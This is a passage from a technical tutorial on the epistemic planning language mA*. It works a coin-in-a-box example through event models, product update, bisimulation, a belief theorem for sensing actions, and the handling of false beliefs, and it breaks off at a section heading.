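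The peek is still deterministic with two designated events. The preconditions of σ and τ contradict each other, so they can never both happen in the same world. If the box is open and A is looking at it, σ is the only designated event that can happen at t, where the coin lies tails up, and τ is the only one that can happen at h, where it lies heads up. If σ were the only designated event, no designated event could happen at h, even though A can peek there too and will see heads.

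An announcement has the same three events and links, with the announced formula φ in place of f, but σ is its only designated event. Announcements in mA* are always true, so the modeller knows in advance that φ holds in the real event. The graph still needs τ because partial observers don't hear what the speaker says, so they consider both σ and τ possible.

This shared definition can let a partial observer learn something it should not. In Baral and colleagues' example, A can shout that the coin lies tails up only if it does and she believes it. The precondition of τ for this shout is therefore that the coin lies tails up, that A believes it, and that the coin does *not* lie tails up. No world satisfies all three conditions, so a partial observer who missed what A shouted could rule out τ and conclude that the coin lies tails up.

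Baral and colleagues don't run into this problem because everyone in their example hears the shout in full. A modeller who wants partial observers can weaken the precondition to require only that A knows *whether* the coin lies tails up. The announcement will still be true, since the precondition of σ already includes φ. Peeking doesn't have this problem because an agent's ability to look into the box doesn't depend on how the coin lies.

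### One action, many occurrences

"A peeks" names a type of action, but an event model represents a token, which is one occurrence of the action with a particular audience. Baral and colleagues credit the logician Andreas Herzig with identifying this as a problem of "action type vs. action token".

Their example is a variant of the coin story in which A has already looked and announces that the coin lies heads up, and only those who are paying attention hear her. A's action is the same no matter who is attentive, but they draw separate graphs for when B and C both are, when neither is, and when only B is. A fourth graph would cover when only C is.

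The number of graphs is easy to work out for a peek. If A peeks and every other agent is either a partial observer or oblivious, there are two options for each of the n − 1 others, and so 2^(n−1) event models. With three agents this makes four:

- B and C both watch.
- Only B watches.
- Only C watches.
- Neither of them watches.

With ten agents there are 512 event models for A's peek alone, and with twenty there are 524,288. If any agent can peek, we multiply by n, which gives twelve event models for three agents. If an onlooker can also be a full observer, for example by standing close enough to see into the box, each agent other than A has three options, and there are 3^(n−1) event models for A's peek alone, or nine for three agents.

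In mA*, the modeller doesn't draw any of these graphs. To evaluate a peek by A in a given state, the planner first computes the frame of reference, then fills in the three events and gives each agent the links for its class. The number of possible graphs is still exponential, but the planner builds only those it needs. Each graph is also small because all the members of a class have the same links. For example, a peek in front of nineteen onlookers still has only three events.

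## Computing the new beliefs after a peek

We can use product update to combine the event model of a peek with the Kripke model from before the peek.

Each world in the new model is a pair (w, e), where w is a world from the old model and e is an event that can happen there. For example, in the world (h, τ) the coin lies heads up and A has looked and seen heads. In (h, ε) the coin also lies heads up, but nothing has happened. Product update builds the new model in three steps:

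1. Form every pair of a world and an event, and keep (w, e) only if the precondition of e is true at w.
2. Give agent i a link from (w, e) to (v, e′) if i has a link from w to v in the old model and a link from e to e′ in the event model.
3. Let every fluent have the same value in (w, e) as it had in w, unless e changes it.

In symbols, the new model M ⊗ U has the worlds and links

S′ = {(w, e) : w ∈ S, e ∈ Ev and (M, w) ⊨ pre(e)}

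R′_i = {((w, e), (v, e′)) : (w, v) ∈ R_i and (e, e′) ∈ Q_i},

where both ends of every link must be in S′. The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the designated event whose precondition is true there. If no designated event has a true precondition, the action cannot take place.

Step 3 is easy to leave out because a peek changes no fluents. In the 2019 preprint of their paper on mA*, Baral and colleagues define a fluent as true after an event exactly when the event assigns it a formula that was true before. Sensing events assign no formulas, so this definition, taken literally, makes every fluent false after a peek. The box would be closed again and the coin would always lie heads up. Their worked example shows that they mean unassigned fluents to keep their values, and *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024)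 includes this rule in the definition.

### One peek by hand

Suppose the box is open, A and B are looking at it, C is not, and all of this is common belief. Nobody knows how the coin lies. The Kripke model again has two worlds, t and h, and each agent has links from each world to both worlds. This time the coin lies heads up, so h is the actual world.

A now peeks. The frame of reference is ({A}, {B}, {C}), and the event model is the one with σ (A sees tails), τ (A sees heads) and ε (nothing happens). Two worlds and three events give six pairs:

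| Pair | Precondition of the event | True in that world? |
|---|---|---|
| (t, σ) | The box is open, A is looking and the coin lies tails up | Yes |
| (t, τ) | The box is open, A is looking and the coin lies heads up | No |
| (t, ε) | ⊤ | Yes |
| (h, σ) | The box is open, A is looking and the coin lies tails up | No |
| (h, τ) | The box is open, A is looking and the coin lies heads up | Yes |
| (h, ε) | ⊤ | Yes |

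Two pairs drop out because in them A would see the opposite of what is in the box. Four worlds remain, and the actual one is (h, τ), because τ is the designated event that can happen at h.

Next come the links. In the old model every agent has a link from each world to both, so the new links depend only on the event model. Take the links from (h, τ):

- A's only link from τ leads back to τ, and (h, τ) is the only remaining world with τ in it. A's only link therefore leads from (h, τ) back to itself.
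- B has links from τ to both σ and τ, so B has links to (t, σ) and (h, τ).
- C's only link from τ leads to ε, which occurs in two worlds, so C has links to (t, ε) and (h, ε).

Doing the same for the other three worlds gives the complete list:

| From | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, τ), actual | (h, τ) | (h, τ), (t, σ) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
| (t, σ) | (t, σ) | (h, τ), (t, σ) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
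| (h, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
| (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) | (h, ε), (t, ε) |
| Number of links | 6 | 8 | 8 |

We can now read off what everyone believes at (h, τ).

**A believes that the coin lies heads up.** A considers only (h, τ) possible, and "tail" is false there, so Bel_A ¬tail is true.

**B believes that A knows whether the coin lies tails up.** B considers (h, τ) and (t, σ) possible. A believes "not tail" at (h, τ). At (t, σ), A's only link leads back to (t, σ), so A believes "tail" there. Kw_A tail is therefore true at both worlds, so Bel_B Kw_A tail is true at (h, τ).

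**B does not know which side of the coin is up.** The coin is heads up in one of the two worlds B considers possible and tails up in the other.

**C believes that nobody knows how the coin lies.** C considers the worlds (h, ε) and (t, ε) possible. In each of these worlds, all three agents consider both possible, so no agent knows how the coin lies.

A theorem about mA*, which we come to in the next section, guarantees results like these for sensing actions in general.

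The last two rows of the table reproduce the old model exactly, with its twelve links. All of C's links lead into this part, and no links lead out of it, so C's beliefs are the same as before the peek.

For mA+, Baral and colleagues arrive at the same result without an event model. They make a copy of the old Kripke model and delete three things from the copy:

- the worlds in which A could not peek (here there are none)
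- every link of an oblivious agent
- a full observer's links between worlds that differ on the sensed fluent, which here means A's two links between heads and tails.

The update then adds links for the oblivious agents from the copy back to the original. The copy describes the beliefs of the agents who noticed the action, and the original is kept to describe the beliefs of those who didn't.

A smaller calculation produces the three-world model that we built by hand for C's mistake. *The logic of ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2014) works through it for Anne's unnoticed look at the coin. The only events are "Anne sees heads" and skip, so there are four pairs of a world and an event. The calculation removes the pair in which the coin lies tails up and Anne sees heads, and links the other three in the same pattern as t*, t and h.

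### Why a link needs both parts

In our example everyone starts out equally uncertain, so the links in the old model rule nothing out. They matter when somebody already knows something. *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA\** (Son 2024), a set of slides by one of the language's creators, has an example in which A already knows that the coin lies heads up. B then looks at the coin while A and C watch.

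A is a partial observer of B's look, so A has a link from "B sees heads" to "B sees tails" in the event model. But A had no link from h to t before the look. Step 2 requires both links, so A has no link between the two worlds of the new model. A still knows how the coin lies, B now knows it too, and only C is uncertain. If we copied the links from the event model without checking the old ones, A would no longer know how the coin lies after watching B look at it.

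The same rule means that product update never links two worlds that were not linked in the old model. This causes a problem, discussed later, for an agent who starts out certain of something false.

### Distracting C, opening the box and peeking

A's whole plan needs three updates, because the box starts closed and C starts out looking at it. This calculation uses the published description of distraction, without the line we added so that attentive onlookers notice it, so B misses the distraction. C misses everything after it.

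A can distract C if both are looking, which is true at t and h. A and C are full observers, and B is oblivious. The event model has two events, the distraction and ε. Both can happen in both worlds, so the result has four worlds. C is looking away in the two where the distraction happened.

**Opening the box.** A has the key in all four worlds, so A can open the box in each. In the actual world, B is looking and C is not, so A and B are full observers and C is oblivious. Combining the four worlds with the two events gives eight worlds.

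When A peeks, the frame becomes ({A}, {B}, {C}). Eight worlds and three events give 24 pairs, but A can see the coin only in the four worlds where the box is open. In each of those, A can see either heads or tails, depending on how the coin lies, which gives four pairs. ε can happen in all eight worlds, which gives eight more, so the final model has twelve worlds.

We can name each world by how the coin lies, followed by the steps that have taken place, with d for the distraction, o for the opening and p for the peek. The actual world is h·dop. In h·op, the box is open and A has peeked, but nobody has distracted C. In h, none of the steps has taken place.

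Only seven of the twelve worlds can be reached from h·dop by following links:

| From | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| h·dop, actual | h·dop | h·op, t·op | h·d, t·d |
| h·op | h·op | h·op, t·op | h, t |
| t·op | t·op | h·op, t·op | h, t |
| h·d | h·d, t·d | h, t | h·d, t·d |
| t·d | h·d, t·d | h, t | h·d, t·d |
| h | h, t | h, t | h, t |
| t | h, t | h, t | h, t |

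The other five are t·dop, h·do, t·do, h·o and t·o. In the last four, A has opened the box but not peeked. No chain of links leads to them because A and B saw both the opening and the peek and C saw neither, so nobody considers it possible that only one took place. A has no link to t·dop, where she has seen tails, because she knows that she saw heads. B has no link to it because B believes that there was no distraction.

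A's three goals are all true at h·dop:

- *Kw_A tail.* A's only link leads back to h·dop, so A believes that the coin lies heads up.
- *Bel_B Kw_A tail.* B considers h·op and t·op possible. A's only link from each of them leads back to the same world, so A knows how the coin lies in both.
- *Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail.* C considers h·d and t·d possible. A has links to both from each, so A doesn't know how the coin lies in either.

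C also believes that the box is still closed. B knows that the box is open but wrongly believes that C is still looking at it. This kind of mistake has to be handled separately.

The plan must also work if the coin lies tails up, because Baral and colleagues define a plan as achieving a goal only if it does so from every possible initial state. The calculation for tails is the same with h and t exchanged. Son allows a model to have several designated worlds, so a planner can follow both cases at once. In the single peek above, t and h would both be designated beforehand, and (t, σ) and (h, τ) afterwards.

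We could also have merged the three event models first and updated only once. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi define a way to combine two event models into one and prove that updating once with the combined model gives the same result as two updates in a row. The combined model for A's plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 events, each with a longer precondition, so updating one step at a time is easier by hand.

### Two slips in the published example

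Baral and colleagues work through a longer plan, in which A also signals to B after distracting C, but they overlook the signal's precondition. B is looking in all four worlds that exist after the distraction, so no pair containing the signal survives the product update, and no actual world is left. By their definition, a plan fails if any of its actions cannot be executed, so this plan fails.

Their calculation continues as if the signal had succeeded. The signal changes no facts, but it doubles the number of worlds from four to eight, and opening the box doubles it again to 16. They then pair each of the 16 worlds with both the peek and ε, and list 32 worlds. But the box is closed in eight of the 16, so nobody can peek there. Their own definition of product update removes the eight pairs that combine a closed box with a peek, which leaves 24 worlds. The preprint has a margin note that this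 part needs rewriting.

Both errors come from not testing a precondition. The eight surplus worlds are harmless here because A and B both saw the box open, and none of their links lead to a world where A peeks into a closed box. But suppose that B looks away while A opens the box, and A then signals to B and peeks. B still believes that the box is closed. If we don't test the precondition, B will believe that A learned how the coin lies by looking into a closed box. If we do test it, B has no links left and so believes every statement. Neither result describes B's beliefs sensibly, but the error is obvious in the second.

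Many of the worlds in such a list are also unreachable. Of the 24 worlds that should remain after the longer plan, only seven can be reached from the actual one, as in the shorter plan. The rest don't affect what anyone believes. Reachability therefore matters when we check common belief. After the three-step plan, for instance, A and B commonly believe that A knows how the coin lies. A's and B's links from h·dop lead only to h·dop, h·op and t·op, and A knows how the coin lies at all three. Someone who checked all twelve worlds would find h·do, where A has not peeked, and wrongly conclude that there is no such common belief.

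A planner can delete unreachable worlds after every step. Product update adds no links between worlds that had none before, so these worlds can't become reachable later.

### How models grow

Without such deletions, models never get smaller. The event ε can happen in every world, so each update keeps all the old worlds and adds a new world for each old one where the action is possible. The number of worlds can therefore double with every action. A 20-action plan that starts with two worlds can end with 2,097,152.

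The number of *reachable* worlds grows only when somebody misses an action. If everyone notices it, no agent has a link from the action to ε, and the old worlds drop out of reach. We can see this by putting back the line that lets B notice the distraction:

| | Start | After distracting C | After opening the box | After peeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Reachable if B misses the distraction | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
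| Reachable if B sees the distraction | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If B sees the distraction, all three agents notice it and the number of reachable worlds stays at two. The number then rises to four when A opens the box without C noticing. If B misses the distraction, the number doubles at both steps, reaching eight. It later falls to seven because A learns which side of the coin faces up.

In mA* there is a limit to this growth. When we follow one of C's links, the steps that C missed disappear from the story, and following another of C's links removes nothing more. The same goes for B. However long the plan, only four versions of events are therefore reachable if B and C are the only ones who miss anything:

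- what really happened
- the same without the steps B missed
- the same without the steps C missed
- the same without either.

The number of reachable worlds is at most the number of starting worlds times 2^k, where k is the number of agents who have missed at least one action. With two starting worlds and two such agents, the limit is eight.

This limit depends on the assumption that everyone who notices an action agrees about who else noticed it. In event models without that assumption, even the reachable part can grow without end. An example is a message that may get lost, followed by an acknowledgement that may get lost, and so on.

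### Merging worlds with bisimulation

Even reachable worlds can be redundant. Two of them may have different histories and still agree on every fact and on everything that anyone believes. Logicians identify such worlds with a *bisimulation*, which is a relation Z between worlds that meets three conditions whenever it relates w to v:

- The same fluents are true at w and v.
- For every agent i and every link of i's from w to some w′, agent i also has a link from v to some v′ such that Z relates w′ to v′.
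- The same holds in the other direction, starting with the links from v.

Two worlds are bisimilar if a bisimulation relates them. The same formulas are true at bisimilar worlds, so we can merge them without changing anyone's beliefs.

To find bisimilar worlds in a finite model, we start by grouping worlds that agree on all fluents. We then separate two worlds in the same group if some agent's links from them lead to different sets of groups, and repeat until no group can be split. Each remaining group becomes one world.

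After the single peek, (h, τ) and (h, ε) start in one group because the coin lies heads up in both, and (t, σ) and (t, ε) start in another. We have to separate the two heads worlds because A's link from (h, τ) leads only to the heads group, while A's links from (h, ε) lead to both groups. We separate (t, σ) and (t, ε) for the same reason, so all four worlds remain.

The result is different in the story where A peeks while only B is watching, signals to C, and then peeks again. If B also notices the signal, the three updates produce 4, 8 and 16 worlds, and four of the final 16 are reachable. In two of these, all three steps took place. In the other two, which are the worlds C considers possible, A signalled and then peeked but had not peeked before the signal.

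We again start with one group for heads and one for tails. A has just peeked in all four worlds, so each of A's links stays within one group. B's and C's links lead to both groups from every world, so neither group needs splitting and the 16 worlds reduce to two. C is still wrong about the first peek, but the formulas cannot refer to the past, and C now correctly believes that A knows whether the coin shows heads or tails.

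Bisimulation cannot merge any of the seven reachable worlds of A's original plan in this way, because no two of them agree on all the fluents. C wrongly believes that the box is closed, and B wrongly believes that C is looking at the box, so the model must include separate worlds for each false belief.

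## What each class of agent is guaranteed to believe afterwards

We built the new model and followed its links to find out what A, B and C believe after one peek. Baral and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the main results for sensing actions in general, so a modeller who knows the frame of reference can predict those results without drawing a model.

We need a symbol for common belief. Let CB_G φ mean that φ is common belief in the group G. (Most papers write C_G φ, which is awkward when one of the agents is C.) Suppose that a sensing action reveals the fluent f and takes place with the frame of reference (F, P, O). Afterwards:

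1. If f is true, then CB_F f.
2. If f is false, then CB_F ¬f.
3. CB_P (CB_F f ∨ CB_F ¬f).
4. For every agent z in O and every formula η, Bel_z η is true exactly if it was true before the action.
5. For every x in F, every z in O and every formula η, if Bel_x Bel_z η was true before the action, it is still true.

The full observers reach common belief in the true value of f. The partial observers commonly believe that the full observers have come to believe one value or the other. Oblivious agents believe exactly what they believed before, and full observers keep their beliefs about what the oblivious agents believe. We assume that no agent starts with a false belief about f, since that can make these guarantees vacuous.

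With A as the only full observer, CB_{A} tail is the same as Bel_A tail, because an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it. The third part then means that the partial observers commonly believe Kw_A tail. If A and B both peek into the box while C watches, the third part also guarantees that C believes that A and B agree about the coin and that each is aware that the other knows.

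A's three goals follow from the frame ({A}, {B}, {C}) alone. The first two parts give Kw_A tail, the third gives Bel_B Kw_A tail, and the fourth preserves Bel_C ¬Kw_A tail. By the fifth part, A still believes C suspects nothing, so A can tell that her plan has worked.

### Why the theorem holds

Each part follows from the links of the event model. Let s be the actual world before the action, and suppose f is true in s. The new actual world is then (s, σ). If f is false in s, the same arguments work with σ and τ swapped.

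A full observer's only link from σ leads back to σ, so if we start at (s, σ) and follow any number of full observers' links, we only reach worlds of the form (u, σ). The precondition of σ includes f, and sensing changes no fluents, so f is true at all of these worlds. This proves the first two parts.

Partial observers have links from σ and τ to both of these events but never to ε. Any chain of their links from (s, σ) therefore ends at some (u, σ) or (u, τ). At (u, σ), the argument we have just used shows that the full observers commonly believe f. At (u, τ), it shows that they commonly believe ¬f. One or the other is true wherever the chain ends, which proves the third part. (The published proof has σ in both cases, but the second should be τ.)

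In their appendix, Baral and colleagues add that the full observers commonly believe the third part too. We can go slightly further and let full and partial observers' links alternate in a chain, since neither kind leads from σ or τ to ε. Everyone who notices the action therefore commonly believes that the full observers have settled on a value:

CB_{F ∪ P} (CB_F f ∨ CB_F ¬f).

For the fourth part, as in the worked example, the worlds that contain ε are an exact copy of the old model, so a formula is true at (u, ε) exactly if it was true at u. An oblivious agent's only link from σ leads to ε, so the agent considers (v, ε) possible exactly if it considered v possible before, and so the agent's beliefs do not change.

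The proof of the fifth part follows two links. A full observer x has links from (s, σ) to worlds (u, σ), and from there an oblivious agent z has links to worlds (v, ε). Each such path matches a path from s to u to v that existed before the action. If x believed that z believed η, then η was true at v, so it is still true at (v, ε). This argument also works if x is a partial observer, although the theorem doesn't mention that case.

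The fifth part uses "if" rather than the "exactly if" of the fourth because a full observer can learn about an oblivious agent's beliefs. Suppose C looked at the coin earlier, everyone knows this, and C is now looking away. A peeks and sees heads. Before peeking, A believed only that C knew which side was up. Now A also believes that C believes it is heads, even though C's beliefs have not changed.

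The last two proofs depend only on ε and the links leading to it. Baral and colleagues prove the same two results for world-altering actions and announcements, whose event models also contain ε.

An earlier version of the theorem, in the mA+ paper by Baral and colleagues, covered only the first four parts and required that no full or partial observer have a view about f in any world of the starting model. That rules out some ordinary cases. For example, if A peeks, signals to C and peeks again, the mA* version applies to the second peek, but the earlier one doesn't because A already knows how the coin lies.

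### Tests for a modeller

We can use the theorem to list what to check after a peek. As before, p means "nobody knows how the coin lies", and we assume all three agents believe p at the start.

- Every full observer should know whether the coin lies tails up.
- Every partial observer should believe that the full observers know this.
- No partial observer should know how the coin lies.
- Every oblivious agent should still believe p.
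- Every full observer should believe that the oblivious agents still believe p.

We need the third test, which doesn't come from the theorem, to catch a mistake in the model that would let B see the coin. B would still believe that A knows which side is up, and the theorem's third part would still be true of B. Baral and colleagues include such a test, ¬Bel_B tail ∧ ¬Bel_B ¬tail, among the formulas they check for A's plan.

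Here are the results for three versions of the peek. In each, the box is open, the coin lies heads up, and there is common belief about who is looking.

| Formula after A's peek | B and C watch | Only B watches | Nobody watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference | ({A}, {B, C}, ∅) | ({A}, {B}, {C}) | ({A}, ∅, {B, C}) |
| Kw_A tail | True | True | True |
| Kw_B tail ∨ Kw_C tail | False | False | False |
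| Bel_B Kw_A tail | True | True | False |
| Bel_C Kw_A tail | True | False | False |
| CB_{B, C} Kw_A tail | True | False | False |
| Bel_B p | False | False | True |
| Bel_C p | False | True | True |
| Bel_A Bel_C p | False | True | True |
| Bel_B Bel_C p | False | True | True |

The table would be the same if the coin lay tails up, because every formula in it is only about whether someone knows which side is up.

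The values of Bel_B Kw_A tail and Bel_C Kw_A tail are enough to distinguish the three cases. The formula in the last row, Bel_B Bel_C p, is true both when only B watches and when nobody does. If B watches, B knows that A has looked and that C missed it, so B believes that C is mistaken. If B is distracted too, B believes that nobody has looked and that C is right. Bel_B (Bel_C p ∧ ¬p) separates these two cases because it is true only when B watches and C doesn't.

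The last column has no partial observers, so the group in the third part of the theorem is empty. The language of mA* allows common belief only for nonempty groups, so a program that generates tests from the theorem has to skip the third part for that column.

A modeller should also write the tests from the story, not from the frame that the planner computes. For example, if we forget the line "x observes peek⟨x⟩", the computed frame makes A oblivious of her own peek, and tests based on that frame all pass. But in the story A is supposed to learn whether tail is true, so the test Kw_A tail fails and reveals the missing line.

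Planners check such formulas by searching for a counterexample. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules for the planner PLATO, which rejects Bel_i φ if it finds a world that agent i considers possible where φ is false. For common belief, PLATO first has to work out which worlds the group's links can reach, and this can be slow. On one benchmark, PLATO took about 18 seconds when actions had preconditions with beliefs nested up to eight deep, and 128 seconds when the preconditions used common belief. The faster configuration of another planner, EFP 2.0, took 151 seconds with the nested beliefs but less than a tenth of a second with common belief.

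### What a partial observer learns

B learns something about A by watching the peek, but nothing about the coin. We can state this exactly. Let ψ be the precondition of the peek, and let χ be any formula without belief operators, such as "the coin lies tails up and the box is open". For a partial observer y,

Bel_y χ is true afterwards exactly if Bel_y (ψ → χ) was true before.

This is because y still considers possible every earlier world in which A could peek. Each such world is now paired with σ if f is true there and with τ if f is false, and its fluents keep their values. If B already believed that the box was open and that A was looking at it, B's beliefs about the facts do not change.

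B can still learn something from the action's precondition. Suppose B doesn't know whether the box is open, but knows that it is open only if the coin lies tails up. When B sees A peek, B learns that the box is open and therefore that the coin lies tails up. The modeller may not expect this, because B hasn't seen the result of the peek.

B's new belief comes from A's links. As we saw when we computed the peek, A believes "not tail" in one of the two worlds that B considers possible and "tail" in the other. Therefore

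Bel_B (Bel_A tail ∨ Bel_A ¬tail) is true, but Bel_B Bel_A tail ∨ Bel_B Bel_A ¬tail is false.

B is certain that A has settled the question but not which way. This is useful to B, who now knows whom to ask.

### How an unchanged belief becomes false

By the fourth part of the theorem, C's beliefs do not change when C misses the peek, but they can become false. C still believes p, which is no longer true. The peek did not change the coin, the box or where anyone is looking, but it changed A's beliefs, and p is a statement about beliefs.

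The formula η in the theorem can itself be about common belief. At the start, it was common belief among all three agents that nobody knew how the coin lay, and C believed that this was common belief. After the peek, it no longer is, because A and B both know that someone knows how the coin lies, but C still believes that it is common belief.

C has no way to discover this by reflection. In every world that C considers possible, p is true, so C also believes that C's belief in p is correct:

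Bel_C (Bel_C p → p).

B believed before the peek that C was right about p, but after watching it, B correctly believes that C is mistaken, even though C's beliefs have not changed.

An unnoticed sensing action can make C wrong about what others believe, but it cannot make C's true beliefs about the coin or the box false, because it changes neither the facts nor C's beliefs about them. A secret world-altering action can make such beliefs false. Baral and colleagues note that an agent who wants others to hold a false belief about a fluent can change the fluent while they are not paying attention.

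### When the model is no longer S5

After an unnoticed peek, C's beliefs no longer satisfy S5, as we saw with t*. C's only link from τ leads to ε, so C lacks the link from the actual world, (h, τ), to itself that S5 requires.

If everyone is a full or partial observer, this cannot happen. The links of both classes in the event model satisfy the S5 conditions, and van Eijck explains in *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* why updating an S5 model with an S5 event model always gives another S5 model.

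If the old model and the event model are both transitive, the updated model is too. Suppose an agent has links from (w, e) to (v, e′) and from (v, e′) to (u, e″). The agent then had links from w to v and from v to u in the old model, and has links from e to e′ and from e′ to e″ in the event model. Since both models are transitive, there are also links from w to u and from e to e″, and product update combines them into a link from (w, e) to (u, e″). The argument for the Euclidean property is similar. An updated world has a link to itself if both the old world and the event have one.

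The update also removes every pair in which the event's precondition is false. These conditions still hold afterwards, because they only require links between worlds that remain. Condition D can fail, as we have already seen, because it requires each agent to have a link to *some* world, and the update may remove the only such world. This can happen even if the old model and the event model are both KD45.

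Burigana and colleagues point out that mA* event models with oblivious agents are KD45 but not S5. They therefore exclude these agents from their proof that planning in part of mA* is decidable.

A single sensing action applied to an S5 model still preserves D. Afterwards, every full or partial observer has a link from each world to itself, and every oblivious agent has a link from (w, e) to (w, ε), so no agent is left without links.

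The S5 property can also come back. If A signals to C after the unnoticed peek and then peeks again with C watching, C learns that A knows how the coin lies. Merging bisimilar worlds, as before, then gives a two-world model that is S5 for everyone. Some unnoticed actions don't make anyone's beliefs false. If everyone already knows that A has seen the coin, C can miss another peek without becoming wrong about anything the formulas can express. The new model has one-way links for C, but merging bisimilar worlds removes them.

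In longer plans, an agent may start an action with a false belief left over from an earlier action, and D is then no longer guaranteed. In *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues look for conditions under which a whole sequence of actions preserves KD45. They define a narrower class of models, called semi-reflexive KD45n, and a class of "primitive" event models. They prove that updating a semi-reflexive KD45n model with a primitive event model always gives another semi-reflexive KD45n model.

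## When an agent starts with a false belief

Suppose A peeks into the box and sees heads, then looks away while B turns the coin over. The coin is now tails up, but A is still sure it is heads up. If A peeks again, she should realise her mistake, but product update gives a different result.

Two worlds are enough to show this. The coin lies tails up in t, the actual world, and heads up in h. A's links from both worlds lead only to h. After the peek, four pairs remain: (t, σ), (h, τ), (t, ε) and (h, ε). The actual one is (t, σ), in which A sees tails. A's only link from t leads to h, and A's only link from σ leads back to σ, so a link from (t, σ) could lead only to (h, σ). That pair does not exist, because A cannot see tails if the coin lies heads up, so A has no links from the actual world.

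As a result, A believes every formula, including that the coin lies tails up, that it lies heads up and that the box is closed. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) shows that announcements can cause the same problem. Alice believes that she locked her office door, Bob tells her that it was open, and product update leaves her believing both.

### How to detect the failure

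The tests we listed for a peek do not detect this. Kw_A tail is true, since A believes both "tail" and "not tail". A modeller has to add a test for ⊥, the formula that is false in every world. Thielscher and Son (2026) point out in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* that Bel_i ⊥ is true exactly when agent i has no links from the actual world. Agents can also believe that *others* hold contradictory beliefs, so the safest check is that each agent has at least one link from every world reachable from the actual one.

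Without this check, a planner can return absurd plans. If the goal is for A to believe some formula, any plan that leaves A without links achieves it.

We can also predict the failure from what the agents believed before the action. Suppose that the action has precondition ψ and reveals the fluent f, that f is true, and that every agent starts with at least one link from the actual world. (If f is false, swap f and ¬f.)

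| Class | The agent loses every link exactly if it believed |
|---|---|
| Full observer | ψ → ¬f |
| Partial observer | ¬ψ |
| Oblivious agent | This cannot happen |

An oblivious agent's beliefs stay consistent because ε can happen in every world. A partial observer who is wrong only about the coin also keeps consistent beliefs. If B is sure that the coin lies heads up and watches A peek, B concludes that A saw heads. B's beliefs become inconsistent only if B is wrong about the precondition, for example if A opened the box without B noticing and now peeks into it in front of B.

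A full observer can lose every link even if she had no belief about f before sensing it. Suppose A doesn't know which side of the coin is up, but believes that it is heads if the box is open. If A then peeks into the open box and sees tails, none of the worlds she considered possible fits what she sees.

### Excluding false beliefs

The simplest approach is to exclude cases where an agent starts with a false belief. In the mA+ paper, Baral and colleagues state that agents cannot discover through a sensing action that they were wrong, and that an announcement cannot correct a false belief.

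An agent can lose all its links even if everyone is right in the starting model, as an example by Son and colleagues shows. Three agents are in a room with a closed box, and the starting model is S5. Two of them see the box being opened, but the third does not. When someone then announces to everybody that the box is open, the third agent is left without links.

Son and colleagues prove that KD45 is preserved under conditions designed to prevent this. A Kripke model is *semi-reflexive* if, from every world, every agent has a link to some world where the same fluents are true. Agents in such a model can be wrong about one another's beliefs, but not about the facts.

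An event model is *primitive* if its links are serial, transitive and Euclidean, its preconditions contain no belief operators, and every link from an event e to a different event e′ meets one of two conditions:

- the same agent also has a link from e to itself
- e′ has the precondition ⊤, and neither event changes any fluent.

A peek passes this test because full and partial observers have a link from each event to itself, and the links of oblivious agents lead to ε, which has the precondition ⊤. Opening the box while C is distracted fails the test because C has no link from the opening to itself and the opening changes a fluent. The guarantee therefore does not cover A's original plan.

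Son and colleagues also consider making the third agent suspicious. They add an event in which the box opens, and the third agent considers both this event and "nothing happens" possible. The later announcement then causes no contradiction. But the agent is no longer oblivious in our sense, because it is no longer certain that the box is closed.

Son and colleagues also discuss an earlier result by Herzig, Lang and Marquis that an update always preserves KD45. The result depends on the assumption that every action is possible in every world, so that the update never removes a pair. Son and colleagues object that nobody can open a locked door without a key. The assumption also fails for σ and τ, each of which is possible only if the coin lies a particular way.

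### The repair in mA*

In mA*, Baral and colleagues deal with the problem by changing the Kripke model before the update. Let s be the actual world, and let φ be f if f is true at s and ¬f if it is false. Agent i has a false belief about φ if Bel_i ¬φ is true at s. For each *full observer* i with such a belief, R_i becomes

(R_i \ {(s, u) : (s, u) ∈ R_i}) ∪ {(s, s)}.

We replace all of the agent's links from the actual world with a single link from that world to itself. We leave all other links unchanged and then carry out the usual product update. Baral and colleagues treat announcements the same way and credit van Eijck with the suggestion behind it.

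In our example, the repair replaces A's link from t to h with a link from t to t. After the update, A has a link from (t, σ) to itself, so A believes that the coin lies tails up and has no contradictory beliefs.

The repair works for only some of the cases in the table above. It does not help a full observer who believes ψ → ¬f without believing ¬f, or a partial observer who is wrong about the precondition. Even where it applies, it can have side effects, as we can see in some small models.

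### Learning about a lamp by looking at a coin

Suppose a lamp is in the next room, where A cannot see it. The coin lies tails up and the lamp is on, but A is sure that the coin lies heads up and does not know whether the lamp is on. The model has three worlds: t·on (the actual world), h·on and h·off. A has links from all three to h·on and h·off.

A now peeks. The repair replaces A's two links from t·on with one link from t·on to itself, so after the update A's only link from (t·on, σ) leads back to itself. A correctly believes that the coin lies tails up, but also believes that the lamp is on. If the lamp had been off, A would have come to believe that it was off.

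If A instead starts out unsure about both the coin and the lamp, A has links to all four combinations. After the peek, only t·on and t·off remain, so A is still unsure about the lamp. The peek is therefore more informative when A is wrong about the coin than when A is unsure about it.

After the repair, A considers only the actual world possible, so for every formula φ, A believes φ exactly if φ is true. This covers formulas about the lamp as well as those about what B and C secretly believe.

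A planner could exploit this. Suppose the goal is for A to know whether the lamp is on, and nobody can look at the lamp. If we add an action that turns the coin over and that only attentive agents notice, the following plan succeeds when the box is open and both A and B are looking:

peek⟨A⟩; distract(A)⟨B⟩; turn⟨B⟩; signal(A)⟨B⟩; peek⟨A⟩.

The first peek makes A certain how the coin lies, and B then makes that belief false without A knowing. The second peek triggers the repair of that belief and also lets A learn about the lamp.

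### What the onlookers believe after the repair

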